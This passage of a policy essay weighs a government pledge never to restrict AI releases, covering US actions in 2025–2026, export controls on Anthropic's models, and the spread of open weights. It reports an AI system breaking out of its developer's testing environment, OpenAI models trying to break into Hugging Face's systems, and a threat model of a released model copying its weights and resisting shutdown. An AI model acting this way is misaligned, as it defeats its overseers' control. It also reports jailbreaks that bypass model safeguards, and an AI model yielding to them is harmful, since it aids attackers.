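| NIH guidelines, 1976 | No date | Much looser by 1982, still in force in 2026 |
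| Gain-of-function funding pause, 2014 | When a new policy was ready, within about a year | Ended after three years and two months |
| Gain-of-function suspension, 2025 | At least until a new policy, due in 120 days | Still in force after 16 months |
| EU halt on GM approvals, 1998 | When labelling and tracing rules were ready | Ended after five years and seven months |

Target dates seem to matter less than one would expect. The NIH guidelines, the only restriction here with no planned end, loosened steadily. American officials missed both of their target dates and faced no consequences, because the restriction continued. The July 2026 policy requires a review at least every four years, but the ban will also stand if the review is late or changes nothing. A date would matter more if the restriction lapsed when officials missed it. Even then, a legislature might keep renewing the restriction,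 as Congress did with its limit on spaceflight rules.

An expert body helped most when it could get the rules changed. The NIH's committee could recommend a change and have the director adopt it within months, without a vote in Congress. Many of its members also used the technique themselves, so they felt the burden of needless rules. This made the rules easier to loosen, and would have done so even if the members had been wrong about the risk. The EU's expert committees had given many of the blocked crops favourable opinions. But politicians made the decisions, and after the mad cow disease scandal of the 1990s, their voters did not trust official assurances about food.

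The hazard also has to be measurable. Scientists could feed altered bacteria to mice and count the infections, and the results persuaded most of those who had been worried. The danger from gain-of-function research is a rare laboratory accident that might kill millions. The government's expert board commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of the risks and benefits, but Lipsitch and the virologists still disagree about what the record of laboratory infections implies. When no experiment can settle an argument, a restriction tends to last until the politics change, and it can return when they change again.

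AI releases have something in common with both. Researchers can test whether a model helps a novice make a virus, and a reassuring result could justify lifting a restriction, much as the mouse experiments did. But they can't test how many people would try to make one, or what a model will do after strangers have altered it. Officials would probably find it much easier to drop a restriction based on a test than one based on a general fear of misuse.

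The delays matter more for AI than they did for biology. Recombinant DNA was as useful in 1982 as in 1976, but a model held back for three years, as long as the gain-of-function pause lasted, would be obsolete by the time its developer could publish it. If a mistaken restriction runs three times as long as planned, the loss from it (L in the formula for the option's value) may roughly triple. In the base case, that is more than enough to favour the pledge.

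## How has the United States treated AI releases in 2025 and 2026?

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict a leading AI model for the first time. It lifted them after 18 days, much sooner than officials had ended the pauses in biology. For the previous 17 months the same administration had argued for fewer rules on AI, so the episode is useful evidence of how long a preference for light regulation lasts once officials become alarmed.

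### Support for open models in 2025

On the day he returned to office in January 2025, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. In May the Commerce Department dropped Biden's AI Diffusion Rule two days before companies had to comply. The rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, though it exempted published weights. Officials complained that it "stifled American innovation", according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog.

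The Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan left developers to choose between open and closed release and called for a supportive environment for open models. Fortune (2025) reported that officials such as David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, were pushing for rapid deployment and minimal regulation. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collects industry praise for the plan.

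The plan was not a pledge. It had no legal force or stated term, and it also asked officials to evaluate leading models for national security risks.

### What preemption does and does not prevent

Congress was meanwhile considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the House had passed in May 2025 as part of a large tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing nearly all laws aimed specifically at AI and put "essentially nothing" in their place, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. Senators tied it to federal broadband money so that it would fit the rules for budget bills. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year compromise, then abandoned it and proposed removing the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it.

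Supporters of a pledge never to restrict AI releases would have gained less from the moratorium than its length suggests. It would have preempted state laws but left the federal government, which is best able to stop a release, with all its powers. California could not have enforced its own AI safety law, but the Commerce Department could still have restricted a model in June 2026, and Congress could still have banned one by an ordinary vote.

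Trump tried again in November 2025, when he called for "one Federal Standard" to replace separate state rules. Two Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, opposed the idea, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. Republican leaders in Congress then dropped preemption from the annual defence bill. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes the Senate majority leader, John Thune, as saying that "both sides are kind of dug in".

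In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so he still needed Congress or the courts to override those laws. Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that he would also need votes from both parties.

### A voluntary test before release

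By the spring of 2026 the White House was drafting an executive order on the models themselves. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives, but he cancelled the event. *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that the draft gave the government 90 days to review a model before release, and that AI companies and Sacks had warned this was too long for a fast-moving industry. Newsday reports that Trump told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. But executives at several of the largest companies told officials that models were only becoming more powerful and that the White House could not put off an order forever.

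Trump signed a lighter version of the order without ceremony on 2 June. It cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Companies may give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release so that officials can test their capabilities. The order also tells the National Security Agency to run classified tests of models' hacking abilities and states explicitly that it creates no mandatory licensing, according to Your AI Reference (2026).

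The administration presented this as help for developers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says government should partner with innovators, "not stifle them". In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied overseeing AI models, saying that doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), though he worried about vagueness. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on a released model.

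### The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone.

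The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of a possible "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. The government had published neither the order nor its legal basis when Just Security examined the case. The order's text became public only when Bloomberg obtained it on 16 June.

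The two sides described the danger very differently. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had gotten Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and resorted to export controls only when the company refused.

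Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that less capable models could find them too. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model the company later tested could reproduce the one exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but if it is correct, the restriction prevented almost none of the harm officials feared, because an attacker could have used another model. In the formula for the option's value, e (the share of harm a restriction prevents) would have been close to zero.

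Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, defended the order before a House committee in July. He neither confirmed nor denied a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation (S&P Global, 2026). When members pressed him, he said such assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and the improved safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The safeguards could still have had a serious gap in one place, but this account makes the order harder to defend.

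### A doubtful legal basis

The Commerce Department relied on the 2018 export control law. Regulations under that law let the department send a company an "is informed" letter, privately telling it that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that most new rules require. Officials had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

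The Harvard Law Review essay points out that, in its letter to Anthropic, the department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a short list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but restricted foreign nationals from every country. The department did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. It also cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technology.

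A larger difficulty is that using a hosted model may not be an export. The "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer a copy of the weights would probably count. But a customer who types a question into Fable 5 sees only the answer, not the weights or the code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and the deemed export rule does not cover object code.

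*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) is somewhat more sympathetic to the government's case. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible on its face, because a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. But he doubts that this could justify cutting off all foreign users unless Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block such answers. He also notes that in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, a bill that would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. The Harvard essay adds that the department's letter targeted the models, not particular answers.

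Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts had little time to settle the question. Similarly, the government relaxed its encryption rules before the appeals court could rehear Daniel Bernstein's case.

The export rules also exempt published software. This exemption seems to fit open weights much better than a hosted model, so the department would probably have had a weaker legal case against an open-weight model that was already published. It could perhaps have acted before publication if it had known about the model in time.

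### What Anthropic agreed to and what users lost

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Anthropic still needed more talks with the government before it could give its other partners, in the United States and abroad, access to Mythos 5.

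Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic also agreed to search for security problems itself, tell officials about malicious use and contribute to standards for later models. Anthropic promised government testers early access, staff to work alongside them, and computing power for their research.

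Most of these commitments resemble the voluntary steps in the June order, but Anthropic made them while its best products were off the market. Lutnick wrote that he had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" fits a licensing system, which the order had disclaimed.

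Customers lost access to Fable 5, the public model, for 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). They could still use Anthropic's older models and those of its competitors, which limited the damage. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software had to switch to other models, and Greenberg Traurig advised them in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to identify which of their staff were foreign nationals. When Fable 5 came back, its new classifier blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so users were still affected after the government had lifted the controls.

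*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. In his July testimony, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June order. Developers may reasonably conclude from this that the testing is voluntary in name only.

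### The August framework

The White House finished the details of the testing scheme in early August and briefed companies on it privately. The scheme covers the most advanced closed models from American developers and exempts open-weight models, according to three people who spoke anonymously to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The administration did not plan to publish the text, so outsiders could not see how it defined "state-of-the-art" or why it exempted open models.

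Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two reasons for the exemption. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, so there is little point in checking the safeguards. The administration also wants American companies to publish more open models and compete with China's. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has said he wants the whole world to prefer American open-source AI.

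The commercial reason is more convincing. Officials could still test what an open model can do without its safeguards, and they would learn more from that than from checking the safeguards. The framework covers hosted models, which a company can switch off within hours, but not published weights, which nobody can recall. Testing closed models gives officials some notice of what open models will soon be able to do, but that helps only if they are prepared to act before someone publishes the weights.

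On 29 September Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a further voluntary accord. The companies promised to maintain internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and set up board committees to review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open turning these steps into law over time, which is nearly the opposite of a promise never to regulate.

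### Preemption with more federal power attached

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill on 4 June, two days after Trump signed his order. It would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. They would have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

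The draft left states free to regulate the use and deployment of models. Release does not fit clearly into either development or deployment, so a state law against releasing a dangerous model might have survived. Courts would have had to decide, and developers could not have been sure of the ruling.

Trahan's office wanted to move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares these laws with the draft, which also covered incident reports, whistleblower protections and independent verification. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the federal minimum into a maximum and stop states from responding to new harms. The Institute for Law & AI thought Congress should not pass the draft as written, but a similar bill with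 narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It would require independent audits and reports of serious incidents, and would narrow the preemption of state laws, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Supporters quoted there also praise its "emergency response authority" and its requirement that developers file reports before deployment. An absolute pledge would forbid this filing requirement, since it puts a condition on release. One sponsor, Erin Houchin, pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The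 bill went to two House committees the same day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since.

In September, Thune, Ted Cruz of Texas and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota discussed a Senate bill that would go further by overriding state AI laws and letting the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Stan reports that a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary might also gain the power to require proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and had not published the bill's text.

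By the end of September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. The election has now passed, and every unpassed bill will lapse on 3 January 2027, when a new Congress takes office.

| Proposal | Limit on the states | New federal power over developers | Position |
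|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Ten years, nearly all AI-specific laws | Almost none | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Three years, laws on development | Published safety plans, with fines | FRONTIER Act replaced the parts on model safety |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Narrower than in the draft | Audits, incident reports and emergency powers | In House committees |
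| Senate talks, September 2026 | State AI laws | Duty of care and power to block releases | No agreed bill by 29 September |

Each time companies have sought relief from state laws, they have had to consider more federal oversight. If that continues, any preemption law that passes may well strengthen the government's option to restrict releases.

### How long the light touch lasted

Within eleven months of publishing the Action Plan, the administration had forced a company to withdraw a model from the market. It had never pledged not to restrict releases, but an investor who had used its 2025 statements to predict its policy would have been wrong.

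The June order may instead reflect hostility between the government and Anthropic. The Pentagon had tried to label the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in 2026, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. If the order was mainly a way to punish Anthropic, it is weak evidence of how governments respond to danger.

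The feud is probably part of the explanation but not all of it. The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and it had started work on testing before the dispute over Fable 5. Officials seem to have become more worried as the models improved, and the feud may have determined which company they treated most harshly.

A pledge in a speech or a policy document would almost certainly not have stopped the officials. A statute would have worked better, but only if its drafters had anticipated the argument that letting a foreigner use a website is an export. The Harvard essay finds even weaker legal grounds in the other laws that officials might have tried, including the president's emergency powers over foreign transactions. Officials willing to stretch one law may stretch another, so a pledge that ruled out only export restrictions would leave a company arguing in court while its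 model was offline.

Critics of a pledge can also cite this case. If Anthropic's account is right, the government acted on a false alarm. In the earlier calculation, breakable pledges did worst when the government broke them mostly over false alarms, though one case cannot establish that it would usually do so.

### Power without published rules

The order is a clear example of the conduct that supporters of a pledge fear. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who observed that the order was not based on formal tests or agreed thresholds. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed it, and said that no such review was required. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s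 Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that developers and their customers were worried about where officials might intervene next.

In the base case of the formula for the option's value, officials wrongly restrict 30 percent of harmless classes of models. Keeping the option to restrict is then worth 0.15 more than the pledge. If officials wrongly restricted 50 percent, the pledge would be worth 1.75 more. A small rise, to about 32 percent, is enough to make the pledge the better choice.

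But the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and customers had good alternatives. If mistakes were usually that short, the loss from each one would be smaller than in the formula. If the loss were half as large, keeping the option to restrict releases would be better by about 0.6, even when officials are wrong half the time. Officials could end this restriction quickly because Anthropic hosted the model and could add a classifier that both sides could test. A developer of open weights could not have repaired its model in the same way after release, so a restriction on an open-weight model might last much longer.

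Anthropic, which the order harmed, said in a statement on the day of the order that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law, but that this order had not met that standard. Published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal would address most of the complaints about what happened in June and still let the government block releases.

A supporter of the pledge can fairly reply that no such process exists. Congress has not created one in the nearly six months since the order, and officials have little reason to define the limits of their power, which nobody knows. On this view, the realistic alternative to a pledge is more letters like the one Anthropic received. But a pledge strong enough to prevent those letters would also have to pass Congress, where even a ban on state laws, which would have left federal power alone, won only one vote in the Senate.

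## Which harms would come too late for repeal to undo?

If Congress passed a pledge never to restrict AI releases and later repealed it, officials would regain their power over unreleased models. They could also act against a hosted model, because its developer can still switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Repeal would do almost nothing about weights already published.

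### Why nobody can recall published weights

The weights of the leading open-weight models are ordinary computer files that take up about one terabyte (Barnett, *The Closing Window*, 2026) and fit on a portable drive. A government can order Hugging Face to delete its copy, but every other copy works just as well, and nobody has a list of the people who downloaded the model or of the people they passed it on to.

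Deletion is hard to prove even for a model that never left its developer's computers. Training spreads copies of the weights over many chips, and developers save versions along the way. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, so a government that doubted a rival's claim to have deleted a model would have no good way to check.

Publishing a model's weights also ends the developer's control over how people use it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, says developers permanently lose the ability to monitor use, ban users and improve safeguards once the weights are public.

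Users can also strip out a model's safeguards, but some recent models hardly need altering. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, and testers got past this by asking again a few times. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards of a model from the Chinese company Z.ai 64 to 100 percent of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but government testers found much the same in another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

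A licence gives little protection either. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that people in China used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

### Training takes thousands of chips, and running takes a few

Training a leading model means processing an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusting the weights. To finish within months, a developer spreads the work over 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips. Running the finished model takes only enough chips to hold the weights in memory and calculate the answers. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, can just about hold a terabyte. They fit in one server, which a small company could buy or rent.

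Running a model can also be very cheap. AISI had several models attempt a long simulated attack on a company network. It estimated that, at advertised prices, a run cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's closed models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

Officials can find a cluster of 10,000 chips, which uses as much electricity as a small town, but they have little hope of finding every server with eight. A restriction therefore works best before training, fairly well before publication, and badly afterwards. The hardware needed for a given level of performance also shrinks over time. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of the leading models within a year or less.

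### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided to. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI more capable than people could wipe out humanity. He judges each danger by whether it would spoil a plan that he and his colleagues proposed in 2025. Under that plan, countries would agree to ban training runs above a set amount of computing, move AI chips into monitored data centres, and limit research that makes smaller training runs more powerful.

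Barnett finds fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to do this, sorts them into four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. The last column below gives the likely effect of a pledge on releases, which he does not discuss.

| Group | Ways to lose the option, with Barnett's rating | Effect of the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Existing chips too scattered to track (difficult); new chip production too scattered to track (difficult); ways to fool the monitoring of chips (reversible) | Small, though people who run models themselves may buy more chips |
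| Limits on training | Training spread over many small sites (difficult); methods that need less computing (almost impossible); new kinds of AI, or models that improve by running for longer (almost impossible); failure of limits on research (difficult) | Some, if published models help outsiders do AI research |
| Dangerous models | Training one (almost impossible); releasing one (almost impossible); releasing one that can run without human help (almost impossible) | Direct, for both kinds of release |
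| Politics | Public dependence on AI (difficult); influence of AI companies (reversible); countries refusing inspection (reversible); weak enforcement (reversible); shifts in world power (difficult) | Some, since dependence grows with use |

The pledge would therefore directly affect only two of the fifteen, but Barnett rates both as almost impossible to reverse. The more frightening of the two is the release of a dangerous model that could obtain computers, copy its weights to them and resist attempts to shut it down. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the internet as ways to stop such a system, and he doubts that even these would be enough.

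Most of MIRI's plan concerns training and chips, which a pledge on releases doesn't cover. A government could keep its pledge and still forbid a company to train a dangerous model. This would do little to reassure developers, since they can't release a model they aren't allowed to train.

The ratings are Barnett's own judgments, and they depend on the goal of stopping all dangerous training everywhere and proving it to rival governments. That is much harder than keeping one model away from most criminals. Barnett accepts that his measures matter less to governments that would settle for less certainty, such as those relying mainly on liability.

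Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" is also broad. It covers models that could cause a catastrophe directly, models that could substantially help someone build a model that would, and models that someone could modify to do either. A very good programming model might soon qualify. A reader who counts only direct danger could accept everything he writes about copying weights and still think very few releases matter.

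His account of copying does not depend on MIRI's view of the danger. AISI uses open weights in some of its own safety research and lists their benefits, but it also says that publishing a model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Barnett is less convincing when he argues that governments should act early because nobody can tell when it will be too late. The uncertainty is real, but it would justify acting early against almost any technology, so the argument also needs an estimate of what early action costs. Barnett thinks his proposals, such as keeping track of chips and making developers report what their models can do, would cost relatively little. The pledge would allow both, unless the government made reporting a condition of release.

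### What happens while legislators argue

Repeal also takes time, and restrictions become less effective in the meantime. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, as researchers find more efficient methods.

Suppose a company trains a dangerous model on 10,000 chips, officials ask for the pledge to be repealed the same day, and the legislature takes 18 months. At the low rate, the computing needed to match the model falls by a factor of 3 a year, or about 5.2 over the delay, so the next developer needs about 1,900 chips. At the high rate, it falls by a factor of 60 a year, or about 465 over the delay, so the next developer needs about 22 chips. The table includes other delays and a middle rate of 10 a year.

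| Time until repeal | Falls 3 times a year | Falls 10 times a year | Falls 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5,800 chips | 3,200 chips | 1,300 chips |
| 18 months | 1,900 chips | 320 chips | 22 chips |
| 3 years | 370 chips | 10 chips | Less than one chip |

At roughly $30,000 a chip, 10,000 chips cost $300 million, 1,900 cost $57 million and 22 cost $660,000. Only a well-funded company could afford 1,900 chips, and officials would probably know about it. A university department could afford 22 chips.

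The example assumes that each rate stays constant and that the later run lasts as long as the original and uses the same type of chip. Faster chips or a longer run would lower the numbers further. The example also leaves out shortages of good data or skilled staff, which would make it harder for a small group to use its 22 chips well.

The high rate needs particular caution. It comes from Aaron Scher, a colleague of Barnett's at MIRI, and describes catching up with a level of ability that somebody has already reached. That may make it the more relevant figure here, where the concern is a latecomer copying a known dangerous model. But nobody has observed the rate holding for many years. If it held for three, a dangerous model could be trained on a fraction of one chip, which looks more like a reason to doubt the assumption than a forecast.

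If the developer publishes its weights during those 18 months, as the pledge allows, others can use the model without training their own. If it does not, more people still become able to train such a model each month, so repeal restores a weaker power than the one the government gave up.

Computing costs fall with or without a pledge, though, so a government that had kept the option to restrict releases would also see it weaken. With rapid progress, a pledge that begins today therefore gives up little in the distant future, when restrictions would hardly work anyway, and a lot in the next few years, when a handful of identifiable companies can build the most dangerous models. A pledge that began a decade from now might give up almost nothing.

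### The foreign models that are already out

All of this matters less if developers abroad publish equally dangerous models. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a 2024 report by the U.S. agency NTIA, warns that if other capable countries do not restrict weights too, the risks "will persist regardless of U.S. policy". It adds that American restrictions could drive investment and talent abroad.

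The objection has become much stronger since then. In July 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasts this with earlier estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

Broader measurements still show a gap between open-weight and closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed leaders. These lags grow by a day every day until a better open-weight model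 comes out, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November.

Other general measurements from 2026 are similar. The research group Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla favours open models, but its estimate of their lag is slightly longer than Epoch's.

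Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones depend on the tests used. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the US frontier in its spring evaluation, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train their models for tests they can see. All of these figures compare released models, and closed labs may have stronger ones they haven't released.

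Hacking ability matters more for a restriction than general ability does. The AISI estimate of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a gap in that range in October 2026 for the newer GLM-5.3.

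Kimi K3 also did much worse at hacking than one would expect from its coding scores. When British and American testers asked it to exploit 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target. The most capable closed models, tested with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 of the 41. In the simulated network attack, Kimi reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

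The gap in the most dangerous skills soon narrowed. By September, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete exploits unaided. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could do so, about five months earlier.

### How the gap changes the arithmetic

The foreign-release objection lowers e, the share of the harm that a restriction prevents, in the formula for the option's value. Suppose a dangerous model would do steady harm for 24 months after publication, until defences caught up, and that a restriction works perfectly until a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model. A restriction that lasts 12 months prevents half the harm, which is the base-case e of 0.5. One that lasts three months, about the lag that Raschka measured, prevents an eighth.

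The table shows the value of keeping the option minus the value of the pledge, with the other base-case figures unchanged. In the third column, a mistaken restriction costs 10 regardless of how long a restriction would be useful. In the last column, officials lift every restriction once an equally capable foreign model is out, so a three-month mistake costs a quarter as much as a year-long one.

| Time bought | e | Restrictions stay | Restrictions end when foreign models catch up |
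|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.125 | −3.60 | −1.46 |
| 7 months | 0.29 | −1.93 | −0.75 |
| 12 months | 0.50 | +0.15 | +0.15 |

On these figures, the pledge is better at every gap measured in 2026. If restrictions stay in place and gain only three months, keeping the option to restrict is better only if p, the chance that a class of models is dangerous, is above about 18 percent, or if H, the harm, is nearly four times as large as in the base case.

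But the table assumes that investors value the pledge equally in every row. A developer has much less to fear from a three-month restriction than from a year-long one, and would probably invest less in response to a promise ruling it out. If the extra investment shrank in the same proportion, the result in the last column for three months would be +0.04 instead of −1.46. Foreign models reduce both the value of the option and the extra investment a pledge can attract.

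### Which releases the objection covers

The objection is decisive for American open-weight models that are weaker than Chinese ones in every way that matters. Amazon published Ergo on 1 December, four weeks after Moonshot published the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro. Blocking Ergo would have protected nobody if both models have the same dangerous capabilities.

A model that is weaker overall can still be the best at one dangerous task. NTIA gives the example of models trained on biological data, which might help someone design a weapon. The measurements above cover only general ability and hacking, and AISI warns against using its tests to draw conclusions about other skills. An official who wanted to dismiss a restriction on a biology model would have to compare that model with foreign biology models.

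The objection is weaker if an American company wants to publish the weights of its best model. A restriction would gain a few months, and it would also protect the American lead, because the release itself would close that gap by letting foreign developers build on the weights and advance faster.

The best hosted models are American and ahead of anything that people can download, so for several months a foreign model is not a full substitute. Restricting them may also slow the development of foreign models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on another model's outputs, may explain Kimi K3's mixture of strengths and weaknesses. If so, Chinese developers partly depend on what American companies release. But a government has less need to act before a hosted release, because the company can withdraw the model later. The company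 cannot take back stolen data, though, or outputs that a rival has already used for training.

The value of a few months also depends on how quickly people can defend themselves. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted partners, who used a five-month lead to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before similar models became public. Software updates may still arrive too late. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

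Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 when OpenAI's models tried to break into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. The formula already accounts for these benefits, because H is net of the good a model does.

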